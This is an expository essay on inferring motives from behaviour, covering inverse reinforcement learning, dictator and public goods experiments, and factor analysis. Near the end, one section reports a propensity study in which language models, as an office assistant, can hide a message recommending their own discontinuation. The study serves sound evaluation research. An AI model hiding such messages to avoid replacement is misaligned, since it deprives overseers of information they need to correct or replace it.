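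Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, because Bob is unlikely to hold the cards he needs. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think she will probably lose, because he is so confident. The two motives give opposite rewards to every outcome of the hand, but either would lead her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about who will win.

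Knowing how Alice reaches her decision would help. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she is trying to lose because she is interested in Bob. This evidence goes beyond her choices, but someone still has to interpret it by establishing that a certain step in her thinking represents her chance of winning. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that would settle the matter only because we already assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

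### Assuming a list of biases

One response is to assume that the agent pursues what she values but makes certain kinds of mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer preferences and mistakes together on this assumption. Their agents can have false beliefs, act with some randomness and discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward *d* periods away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures how impatient they are. Such an agent may drop a plan when the time comes to carry it out, like the worker who plans to save and then spends the money. She is called *sophisticated* if she foresees this and *naive* if she does not.

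In one example, a diner sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up in the shop. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so if she knew about it, she is unlikely to have wanted doughnuts all along. A program that infers preferences from behaviour concludes that she either acts very erratically or is naive and gave in to temptation. If she was naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

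The program can reach the opposite conclusion if it is given a different list of biases. Suppose the diner buys doughnuts on two trips, and on a third takes a long detour around the shop to reach the café. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as random. Researchers call this kind of error *misspecification*, and Skalse and Abate study it in a series of papers, including *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

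Evans and colleagues then compared their model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants saw evidence that the diner liked the café and learned that she knew which places were open. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or took the detour to avoid it. In the second, 71 participants had no such information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common kinds of explanation were the three the model favoured. In the third, 50 participants saw the three trips, and 54% judged that the diner preferred the café.

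These experiments show that people don't simply assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what she likes best. The 54% is weak evidence that most people agree with the model, because the reported margin of error is seven points either way. The experiments don't show that the model finds the right preferences either. The diner is a figure on a map, and the model is judged by whether it agrees with people, whose shared assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot justify. The model also excludes the minimiser from the start, because its agents always choose at random or lean towards what they value.

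### Finding the mistake first

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) try to establish what a person believes before inferring what she wants. They note that even theories of perfectly rational choice need assumptions that choices cannot confirm. For example, a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without offering a choice. Economists rightly ignore this possibility, but they do so by assumption, since her choices could never reveal it.

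Köszegi and Rabin measure beliefs with bets. To find out how likely a woman thinks a coin is to land tails, they ask her to name a number *q* between 0 and 1, then draw another number *r* at random. If *r* is below *q*, she bets on tails and wins $1 with probability 1 − *r* if tails comes up. Otherwise she bets on heads and wins $1 with probability *r* if heads comes up. If she thinks tails has probability *p*, the first bet gives her a *p*(1 − *r*) chance of winning and the second a (1 − *p*)*r* chance. The first is better exactly when *p* is greater than *r*, so she does best by naming *p*, her true estimate.

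Suppose someone says the probability of tails is 0.5 before any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. The coin is fair, so she seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads. After six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. Each time she attaches blueberries to the outcome she wrongly thinks is more likely, so we can infer that she prefers blueberries.

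This is a good answer to the view that mistakes make preferences unknowable, but it assumes that she would rather have a higher chance of winning money, which excludes the minimiser, and that she values money equally whichever way the coin lands. Someone could drop the second assumption and suppose that she enjoys betting against streaks. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", and most people would agree, but ruling them out is a normative assumption too. The second assumption also fails in some ordinary cases. An investor who owns shares may bet on a crash she thinks unlikely because she would need the money more if it happened.

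Detecting a mistake may not be enough to show what someone wants. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but asks for one during labour. Perhaps she could not imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or perhaps she understood the pain but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. They suggest looking for other predictions on which the two theories differ. In another of their examples, people who are hungry now may bet that they will order a large meal later, even though their order will depend only on how hungry they are then. Poor imagination explains this mistake, but weak self-control does not. Similarly, if the woman's forecast changed with how much pain she was in when she made it,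 that would favour the theory that she could not imagine the pain.

### A test with assigned motives

Any of these methods is hard to check on people, because nobody has an independent record of their motives. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) instead studied computer agents whose motives they had assigned. They instructed Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play a text-based dungeon game as 36 different characters. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". They then trained classifiers to recover the assigned character from 10,338 recorded games.

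The classifiers identified the motivation 98–100% of the time (guessing would give 25%), but the belief system only 34% of the time (guessing would give 11%).

The first figure is weak evidence of how easily an observer could discover an unknown motive. Starace and Soule's classifiers had thousands of labelled examples and only four possibilities to choose from. The game also contained objects that the researchers had scored for consistency with each motivation. Taking a heavy golden idol, for instance, earned 10 points for wealth and none for speed. The researchers kept only games that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the assigned character, which removed many games in which an agent's behaviour was a poor guide to its instructions. The classifiers also saw the questions that agents asked during play, including one about how much a sceptre was worth.

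In a further test, Starace and Soule gave the same classifiers games played by three other language models. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% on motivation, and to between 11% and 22% on belief systems. The classifiers had partly learned how one model acts out a motive, and this did not carry over well to models with a different style. A classifier trained separately on each model might do better, but Starace and Soule did not test this.

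The nine belief systems more closely match the problem of the generous dictator. A lawful good agent helps others out of obligation, a neutral good one out of compassion, and a lawful neutral one when the rules require it. All three may do the same thing, and the classifiers often confused them. The classifiers were better at recognising evil characters, possibly because betrayal has fewer explanations than help. However, Starace and Soule acknowledge that the model's safety training may have made its evil characters unusually easy to spot.

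The labels are also less reliable than they seem, because the researchers know what they told each agent to be but not whether it acted from that motive. In one game, an agent told to be chaotic evil reported a prison warden's cruelty to the authorities, and the scoring system rated this as 0.9 consistent with its character.

### What each assumption allows

An observer can assume that agents are partly rational, without assuming that they are perfectly so. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies what he can learn from several imperfect agents if he can state a limit on how far each falls short of the best policy. He then gets a set of possible reward functions. A strict enough limit excludes the minimiser, who does as badly as possible by her own standards. It does not exclude someone with no rewards at all, because every policy is equally good for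 her.

| What the observer assumes | What he can infer from behaviour | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the decision procedure | What the agent will do, if he knows her whole policy | Every reward function |
| She is rational, and he sees her in one environment | Her reward function, up to shifts between situations | Whether she values an act or what it leads to |
| She is rational, and he sees her in enough different environments | Her reward function, apart from scale and zero point | Which considerations give the outcomes their value |
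| She falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount | A set of reward functions | Which member of the set is hers |
| She pursues what she values, with biases from a known list | Probabilities for her preferences and biases together | Whether the list is complete |
| She wants money, and equally so whatever happens | Her beliefs, and preferences hidden by mistaken beliefs | Which theory of the mistake is right |
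| Her motive is on a short list, and he has labelled examples | The best match on the list | Motives that are not on the list |

A researcher can test some of these assumptions. If he thinks the worker procrastinates, he can shorten the form and see whether she starts to save, provided he assumes she is broadly trying to get what she values. He cannot test that assumption the same way, because the minimiser and the rule-follower would respond to the shorter form exactly as she does.

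If she does start to save, he has good evidence that the paperwork was holding her back. But to conclude that she would want to save on reflection, he also has to assume that avoiding the form was a mistake.

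## Experiments that separate the motives behind the same act

Shortening the worker's form to see whether she starts to save is a small experiment on her motives. Psychologists and economists have used the same method to study why people help, give and cooperate. They change the situation so that two motives predict different acts, then see what people do.

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) explains the reasoning with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who has money. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Being nice to Frank that morning served both aims, but the tickets let her go to the concert without him, so her choice of John suggests that she was after the concert.

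Frank could interpret this because he had already considered that Suzie might want to go to the concert, and because the tickets let her go without him. He also assumed that she acts sensibly on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption, and the experiments on human motives below all rely on it. Given the assumption, Suzie's choice is good evidence that she was not after Frank's company, but it doesn't prove that she was after the concert. She may have wanted a favour at work that somebody else did for her over lunch.

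### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson used this method to find out why people who feel empathy for someone in distress tend to help. Batson and Shaw define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is another person's welfare, and egoism as motivation whose ultimate goal is one's own. A goal is ultimate if the person pursues it for its own sake. Someone who enjoys having helped can still be altruistic if the enjoyment was a by-product and not her ultimate goal.

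According to the most popular egoistic explanation, watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and people help to make that feeling stop. To test this, Batson and his colleagues had participants watch a "worker" who seemed to react badly to a series of electric shocks. Participants could volunteer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The experimenters told some participants that they would have to keep watching if they refused, and others that they would see no more. Leaving relieves the observer's distress about as well as helping does, but it doesn't help the worker.

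In one of these experiments, published in 1981, 44 female students watched a worker called Elaine. To raise or lower their empathy, the experimenters told each student that Elaine's questionnaire answers were either much like her own or very different. The table shows how many volunteered to take Elaine's place.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

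If all the students had wanted only to end their own distress, fewer should have helped when leaving was easy, whatever their level of empathy. This happened in the low-empathy group but not in the high-empathy group. Each percentage comes from only 11 students and so is unreliable, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments of this kind.

A student who expected to feel guilty all evening might help Elaine even when free to leave, because the memory of her suffering would remain. Batson and others therefore tested guilt and shame separately. Fultz and colleagues led some participants to believe that nobody would know if they refused to help a lonely young woman. Empathy still increased helping, which counts against fear of disapproval as the motive.

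To test whether people helped out of fear of self-reproach, the experimenters gave them excuses for not helping. In one study, a pledge form showed that either five or two of the previous seven people had agreed to help. Participants with low empathy helped less when most others had refused, but those with high empathy did not. In another study, volunteers had to pass a test before they could take the shocks. When the experimenters said that most students failed it, a participant who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then make little effort. Participants with low empathy did worse when they believed the test was hard, while those with high empathy did better, as we would expect if they really wanted to qualify.

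Pride is another possible motive. Someone who helps in order to feel good about helping should be disappointed if the problem disappears before she can do anything. But when participants with high empathy learned that the other person would not receive the shocks after all, their mood improved whether or not they had been the ones to help.

In 1989 Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that people who feel empathy help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. The mood study could not count against this motive, because someone who wants to share another's relief doesn't mind who brings it about. To test the proposal, researchers had to vary whether participants expected to hear how the person got on. Batson and his colleagues later ran such experiments and concluded that the results did not support the proposal.

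Batson and Shaw take more than 20 such experiments as impressive support for the existence of altruism. The experiments do show that several specific selfish motives fail to explain why people who feel empathy help, and the test with the qualifying standard is hard to explain away. The inference to altruism is less secure, because it relies on ruling out the alternatives. Batson and Shaw themselves mention a motive that is neither altruistic nor egoistic, the desire to uphold a principle of justice. A student who thought it unfair that Elaine should suffer alone might have volunteered for that reason.

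### Paying to leave the game

Economists have offered players in the dictator game a similar way out. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) describes an experiment in which 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10 with another student in the room, who did not yet know about the game. The experimenters then unexpectedly gave each dictator the option to take $9 and leave, in which case the other student would get nothing and never learn about the game.

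A dictator who cares only about the payoffs has no reason to take the offer. A selfish dictator does better by staying and keeping $10, and one who cares about the receiver can stay, keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators (28%) took the offer, including two who had planned to keep all $10.

The dictators who left may have been avoiding the receiver's judgement, but Dana and colleagues saw three other explanations. The dictators might have felt less responsible for the receiver if they left, preferred a situation in which they could not share, or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to leave. The researchers tested these explanations in a second study, in which 21 dictators played the original game and 24 played a private version. In the private version, the receiver would find any gift attached to a note thanking him for his time and would not know that another student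 had sent it. The three explanations apply equally to both versions, but nine of the 21 dictators left the original game and only one of the 24 left the private one.

Across the two studies, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something in the original game left instead. Dana and colleagues conclude that people often give because they do not want to violate others' expectations, without caring much about their welfare. They suggest the following formula for such a dictator:

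utility = money she keeps − α × (gap between her gift and what she thinks the receiver expects)

Here α measures how much she minds the gap. Suppose she thinks the receiver expects $5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α to her, and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. If α is 2, keeping everything is worth 0, so she gives $5 when she has to play but would rather leave. If α is 0.5, keeping everything is worth 7.5, so she gives nothing when she has to play but would still pay a dollar to leave. The formula therefore explains why both generous and selfish dictators took the offer.

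The formula also implies that a dictator who gives $2 or more only to meet expectations should prefer to leave with $9, since she keeps at most $8 by staying. But 26 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something stayed in the game. Some of them may have given only $1, or felt bound by a decision they had already made, but the formula is unlikely to explain them all. In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave money to someone who would never know that another student had sent it. Dana and colleagues accept that some people genuinely care about others.

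Leaving may even reflect a kind of concern for the receiver. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox study people who receive money in a trust game and must decide whether to repay the trust. More of them kept the money when the other player could not tell that they had betrayed him, although the payoffs were the same. Li and Cox suggest that people take into account how much it hurts to be betrayed. A dictator might similarly leave to spare the receiver the disappointment of getting nothing. This plausibly explains the two dictators in the first study who left after planning to keep everything, but not someone who had planned to give $5, which would probably have pleased the receiver.

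### Choosing not to know

A dictator can also avoid pressure to give by staying ignorant. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber had dictators choose between two options. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B gave them $5 each. About three-quarters chose B.

In another version, published with the first in 2007, dictators knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B but did not know what the other player would get. He was equally likely to get $1 from A and $5 from B, as before, or the reverse, in which case A was better for both of them. The dictator could find out by clicking a button for free. Someone who wants the other player to do well has good reason to click, because clicking shows her whether their interests conflict. But 44% of dictators did not click. Among all dictators whose options did conflict, whether or not they had clicked,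 only 38% chose B.

A stable preference for fair outcomes cannot explain that drop. Many dictators who would have chosen B in the original game seem to have wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair, which they could do by staying ignorant while taking the extra dollar. Other researchers confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, so fear of the experimenter's judgement is probably not the whole explanation. But some dictators may not have bothered to click, and their behaviour looks the same as that of dictators protecting their self-image.

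The size of the effect also depends on details that nobody fully understands. When Lind and colleagues used a very similar design, 78% of dictators uncovered the payoffs, and dictators were not significantly more selfish than in the version without hidden information.

### Fundraisers at the door

These experiments took place in laboratories, where participants may feel watched or find the task artificial. Dana and colleagues cite Samuel Gaertner's 1973 study of ordinary phone calls. A Black caller told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask. Gaertner concluded that they helped mainly because refusing would have made them look racist. Some may have hung up early for other reasons, such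 as being busy, but someone keen to help would have stayed on the line to find out what the caller needed.

In a 2012 study, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier tested a similar idea on charitable giving. Their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in the Chicago suburbs, some of which had found a flyer on the door beforehand giving the time of the visit. People who enjoy giving have no reason to avoid the fundraiser and may make a point of being at home. People who give only because it is awkward to refuse can go out or ignore the bell.

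The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, and most of the lost donations were under $10. DellaVigna and his co-authors estimate that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 when the charity was local, and $1.40 when it was from another state.

This is strong evidence that many small donations depend on the donor being face to face with the person asking, but weaker evidence of what the donors were avoiding. Some people may dislike having any stranger at the door, but would have given a few dollars willingly once the conversation had started. The estimates of $3.80 and $1.40 come from a model that treats avoidance as a response to social pressure, so they cannot confirm that it is one. The flyer also doesn't show why the remaining donors gave. They may have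 cared about the charity or enjoyed thinking of themselves as generous.

### Adding an option to take

Other researchers have kept dictators in the game but changed their options. In an experiment List published in 2007, both players began with $5 and the dictator had another $5 to share. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when they could take as much as $5, only 10% did.

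Someone who gives $2 when she could give nothing seems to think that the other player should have a little more. She would normally prefer giving nothing to taking a dollar from him, so being able to take a dollar should not affect her choice. Yet the number of givers fell by half when that option was added. Like the donor who gives only when the charity asks for a small amount, she changes her choice because of an option she ought to ignore. A fixed ranking of payoffs cannot easily explain this, even though Andreoni and Miller found that such rankings fit people's choices very well when only the price of giving varied.

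A dictator who is following a norm might give in the ordinary game but not when she can also take money. In the ordinary game, keeping everything is the meanest thing she can do, so giving a dollar or two sets her apart from people who would do that. When she can also take, keeping what she has looks like restraint. List also ran a version in which both players had earned their money, and most dictators neither gave nor took. This suggests that respect for ownership can matter more than how much each player ends up with.

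Nicholas Bardsley, who published similar experiments in 2008, found that people who would have given money often took it when they had the chance. He considers it possible that people value an option differently depending on what else is available, but thinks a simpler explanation fits his results better. In an ordinary dictator game, the only action available is giving money, so participants may assume that the experimenter wants them to give. If he is right, some of the gifts are poor evidence of how people behave outside the laboratory.

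Bardsley's explanation and the norm-based one are difficult to separate, because a participant who wonders what the experimenter expects is also working out which norm applies. Hiding the dictators' choices from the experimenter might not help, since a dictator could still do what she thinks she is supposed to do.

### Cooperation or confusion

Contributing in a public goods game always costs a player more than she gets back. In a 2001 experiment, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked people how much they would contribute for each amount that others might contribute. Many would give more when others gave more, and the researchers called them *conditional cooperators*. Others, the *free riders*, would contribute nothing. When people play the game repeatedly, contributions usually start high and then fall. The standard explanation is that conditional cooperators become frustrated with free riders.

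Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West suspected that many contributors had not understood the game. In an experiment published in 2016, they had people play with computers. The participants knew they were playing with computers and that their contributions would not benefit anyone else. They still divided into the same types as before, and how a person played with computers correlated with how she played with people. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most money contributed more, and the usual comprehension questions did not guarantee that participants understood.

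In *Validation is a Galilean enterprise*, McAuliffe and McCullough (2017) argue from this work that contributions do not reflect cooperativeness at all. On their account, only free riders reliably see from the start that contributing nothing earns them the most, whatever the others do. Conditional cooperators wrongly believe that their most profitable choice depends on what others contribute, and they contribute less over time because they discover that contributing never pays.

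Contributions to a computer show that people can contribute without caring about anyone who benefits, but not that people who contribute to a group of people do so for the same reason. The relevant comparison is how much more people contribute when others stand to gain. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban made this comparison in 2002 and attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion, so the other half needs another explanation.

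Defenders of social preferences have also tried to remove the confusion. In 2024 Guangrong Wang and colleagues gave participants more training and a question that directly tested whether they knew which choice would earn them the most. These participants contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and the mix of types differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who contribute to computers may be following a social norm, and conclude that social preferences, not confusion, explain contributions when people play together.

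Their evidence is a good reply to the claim that confusion explains everything, but the suggestion about norms creates a problem for both sides. If people carry a norm of matching others into a game with a computer, their contributions in that game are not the mistakes that Burton-Chellew and his co-authors believe them to be. But some contributions to human groups may then come from the same norm, not from concern for the people who benefit. The extra amount that people contribute when playing with humans is better evidence of concern for others than the total, though it could also reflect a wish to look good to the other players.

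### What a game can measure

McAuliffe and McCullough were replying to Ulrich Frey, who had looked for the same types of player in an online strategy game called Ikarium. Frey found a share of free riders similar to that in laboratory studies, but smaller shares of conditional and unconditional cooperators. He took this as mixed but encouraging evidence that we can learn about cooperation elsewhere from the public goods game.

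McAuliffe and McCullough object that similar behaviour in two settings does not show whether one can stand in for the other. They draw on the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who contrasted Aristotle's practice of classifying things by how they look with Galileo's practice of classifying them by the laws that produce them. On the Galilean view, a game validly measures a motive only if that motive produces people's behaviour in the game. The results should then carry over to any situation that engages the same motive, however different it looks.

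One study compared giving in the dictator game with returning misaddressed letters. People who gave more were somewhat more likely to return a letter, and the researchers concluded that the dictator game measures fairness. McAuliffe and McCullough reply that people return letters because of norms about lost property, which differ from norms about fair division. The correlation between the two acts is therefore weak evidence about either motive.

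Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game and paying to punish a stingy stranger in the third-party punishment game both involve giving up money to punish someone, so many researchers treated them as the same behaviour. But third-party punishment disappeared when experimenters removed the pressure to do what the experiment seemed to call for, whereas people still rejected low offers in a version of the ultimatum game where the proposer kept his share even if the offer was refused.

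These results are a good reason to treat third-party punishment and the rejection of low offers as different acts. McAuliffe and McCullough go further, saying that third-party punishers want to appear moral, while responders who reject low offers are concerned with respect. A responder who rejects an offer even though this leaves the proposer's money untouched cannot be trying to make him poorer or to equalise the payoffs. She may want respect, but she may also be angry, or unwilling to take part in a division she thinks is wrong.

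The general argument is right, but it means we can't say what a game measures until we know which motive produces the behaviour in it. McAuliffe and McCullough are too confident that the motive has been settled for the public goods game, given the evidence that people contribute more when others benefit.

### Creating a motive and looking for it in the brain

The experiments so far start with an act and look for its motive. In a 2016 study in *Science*, Grit Hein and colleagues instead tried to create a particular motive, then looked for signs of it while people behaved in the same way.

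Researchers induced empathy in some participants by having them watch a partner receive painful shocks. They induced reciprocity in others by having a partner give up money to spare them from shocks. Participants then chose, in a brain scanner, how to divide money between themselves and the partner. Either experience could lead to the same generous choice. The amount of activity in the relevant brain regions did not predict which experience a participant had had, but connectivity, meaning how activity in one region influences activity in another, predicted it with high accuracy. After empathy, the main influence ran from the anterior cingulate cortex to the anterior insula. After reciprocity, there was also a strong influence in the opposite direction, and an even stronger one from the insula to the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

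This is impressive, because the acts did not distinguish the two groups. But the scans show which experience a participant had, and Hein and colleagues have to assume that each experience produced the intended motive. The motive label describes what the researchers did, as it does for the computer agents that Starace and Soule told to seek wealth or safety. Watching someone in pain may also cause guilt or distress, and either might produce the pattern in the scans. The scans might even differ because one group remembered a shock and the other a favour, whatever the participants' reasons for giving.

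They found that participants who were mostly selfish at the start became more generous after the empathy experience, but not after the reciprocity one. This finding does not depend on the scans, so an experimenter can build on it without settling what the connections between brain regions mean.

### The motives nobody thought of

These designs can only rule out motives that a researcher has thought of and that predict a change in behaviour when the experimental conditions change. This is why the wish to share another's relief remained a possible explanation after years of research on empathy and helping. In the private dictator game, a new explanation would remain possible if it depended on what the receiver knew, because the experimenters changed nothing else.

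Changing the situation also usually affects more than the motive researchers want to isolate. Telling a student that Elaine resembles her may increase her empathy, but it may also make her think that she could be next. Replacing a human partner with a computer removes other people's earnings from the game as well as their opinions. Researchers can address a specific problem like this by running another version of the experiment, and most of this research has progressed that way, but they have to think of the problem first.

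A difference between groups may also not reveal individual motives. Nine dictators left and twelve stayed, which shows that the receiver's knowledge mattered to some people, but not why any one of the twelve stayed.

### Varying the situation for language models

The UK AI Security Institute has applied the same method to language models on a much larger scale. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studies "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own in ways people would disapprove of. In one scenario, an AI office assistant that selects messages for the chief executive can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

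If a model hides the message, it may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it would have steered the model into almost any behaviour. Counting how often the model hides the message does not distinguish these explanations. Removing only the threat from the scenario is more informative, because the threat has a special role only in the first explanation.

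Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 scenarios and varied 12 features of them independently to estimate the effect of each. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it, a threat to replace it, and whether the unsanctioned act would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently. The researchers collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models.

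Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against a mistake that could affect any of the experiments above. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat was irrelevant, because the researchers chose the original version for its unusually high rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi's team tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

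Overall, the strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. More capable models showed no clear trend towards either group of features, although there was some evidence that they responded more strongly to conflicts between goals. Whether the unsanctioned act would succeed had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not mainly pursuing results. However, the scenarios often mentioned this feature only briefly, and the researchers did not know whether the models had taken it into account.

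Even the large effects have several explanations. In a scenario about buying computer equipment, some models failed to send an urgent email that the user had requested, and they almost never did this unless goals conflicted. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which may have been caution. They call the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" suggests that the models acted on values that differ from people's.

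## How factor analysis looks for motives in behaviour

Factor analysts usually look for motives by giving many people the same set of tasks, rather than by changing the situation as an experimenter would. They work out which behaviours go together, then ask whether a few unobserved variables could account for the pattern. Charles Spearman introduced the method in 1904 to study intelligence, and psychologists now also use it to study personality and attitudes. It summarises differences between people well, but correlations alone can't show that a factor is a motive.

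### From correlations to loadings

Suppose several hundred people play a dictator game and a public goods game, then get a chance to donate to charity. A correlation measures how closely two behaviours go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and it is negative if one falls as the other rises. Say dictator gifts correlate .48 with contributions to the public good and .40 with donations, and contributions correlate .30 with donations.

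A *factor* is an unobserved variable that a researcher introduces to account for correlations like these. She first rescales each measure so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. She then assumes that for every person:

measure = loading × factor + remainder

The *loading* is the weight that links the measure to the factor. The remainder covers everything else that affects the measure, such as whether the person understood the rules. The researcher assumes the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another. If gifts in the dictator game have a loading of .8, people one standard deviation above average on the factor will give, on average, .8 of a standard deviation more than the typical dictator.

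On these assumptions, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. If the three loadings are *a*, *b* and *c*, then *ab* = .48, *ac* = .40 and *bc* = .30. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives *a*² = .48 × .40 / .30 = .64, so *a* is .8, *b* is .6 and *c* is .5. A measure's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. For dictator gifts, that share is 64%, and the remainder accounts for the other 36%.

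The exact fit is not evidence that the factor exists, because the researcher had three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. Adding a fourth measure makes a test possible. If hours of volunteering correlate .32 with gifts, .24 with contributions and .20 with donations, a loading of .4 for volunteering fits all three. But if volunteering correlated .50 with donations instead, the loading for gifts would be .8 when calculated from the original three measures and about .5 when calculated from gifts, donations and volunteering, so no single factor could fit all the correlations. Spearman ran checks of this kind across whole tables of correlations, as Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of g's*.

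Factor analysis can produce an impossible answer even with only three measures. Suppose gifts correlate .6 with both contributions and donations, which correlate .3 with each other. The squared loading for gifts is then .6 × .6 / .3 = 1.2, so the factor would have to account for 120% of the variance in gifts. The remaining variance would be −.2, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares.

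Psychologists call this a *Heywood case*, a term that also covers a remainder variance of exactly zero. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) cites a 1967 study in which Karl Jöreskog found Heywood cases quite often in 11 data sets.

The correlations themselves are valid, and people could easily produce them. A norm of equal division might affect both gifts and contributions, while concern for the needy affects both gifts and donations. Gifts would then correlate strongly with both contributions and donations, even though no single factor affected all three. A Heywood case can also arise by chance in a small sample. *Heywood cases in unidimensional factor models and item response models* (2021) finds that larger samples make a Heywood case less likely if it is due to chance, but more likely if the true correlations imply it.

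Researchers sometimes drop the offending measure, but *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025) warns that the problem often moves to another. They may also use statistical methods that keep the variances positive, which give usable loadings but do not make a single factor any more plausible.

### Choosing the factors

With more measures, a researcher has to decide how many factors to use. One common method is to find the weighted sum of the measures that captures as much of their total variance as possible, then the next such sum unrelated to the first, and so on. The variance that each sum captures is its *eigenvalue*. If 16 measures all correlate .5 with one another, the first eigenvalue is 8.5 and the other 15 are .5 each, which suggests one factor. If the measures are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1.

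A popular rule is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1. This tends to keep too many, because the eigenvalues always average 1 and some will exceed it by chance even when the measures are unrelated. Comparing them with eigenvalues from random data is safer. The researcher can also add factors one at a time until the loadings reproduce the correlations to within sampling error. In a very large sample, though, this test can lead the researcher to add factors that explain only trivial discrepancies.

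Even when the number of factors is fixed, different sets of factors can fit the same correlations equally well. Suppose that, among four honest or helpful acts, donating money correlates .58 with helping a neighbour, returning lost property correlates .58 with paying fares that nobody checks, and every other correlation is .40. The table shows the loadings for three two-factor solutions, each of which reproduces these correlations apart from rounding.

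| Measure | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donates money | .70 and .30 | .71 and .28 | .76 and 0 |
| Helps a neighbour | .70 and .30 | .71 and .28 | .76 and 0 |
| Returns lost property | .70 and −.30 | .28 and .71 | 0 and .76 |
| Pays unchecked fares | .70 and −.30 | .28 and .71 | 0 and .76 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | .69 |

In the first solution, people differ in general decency, and a second factor distinguishes kind people from law-abiding ones. In the second solution, kindness and respect for rules are unrelated, but each affects all four acts. In the third, each act depends on only one of these traits, and people who are high in one tend to be high in the other. Moving between such solutions is called *rotation*, because it turns the axes on a graph of the loadings.

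Researchers usually prefer a rotation in which each measure loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. The most common method, varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated and would produce the second solution. Methods that let factors correlate would produce the third. Preferring a rotation that is easier to interpret is sensible, but people's motives need not fit such a simple pattern.

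In *exploratory* factor analysis, the researcher chooses a rotation after seeing the correlations, whereas in *confirmatory* analysis she states in advance which measures load on which factors. If she specifies the third solution, she fixes four loadings at zero, so she can no longer rotate the factors freely and her model can turn out to be wrong. It would be wrong if, for instance, donating correlated with returning lost property much more strongly than helping a neighbour did.

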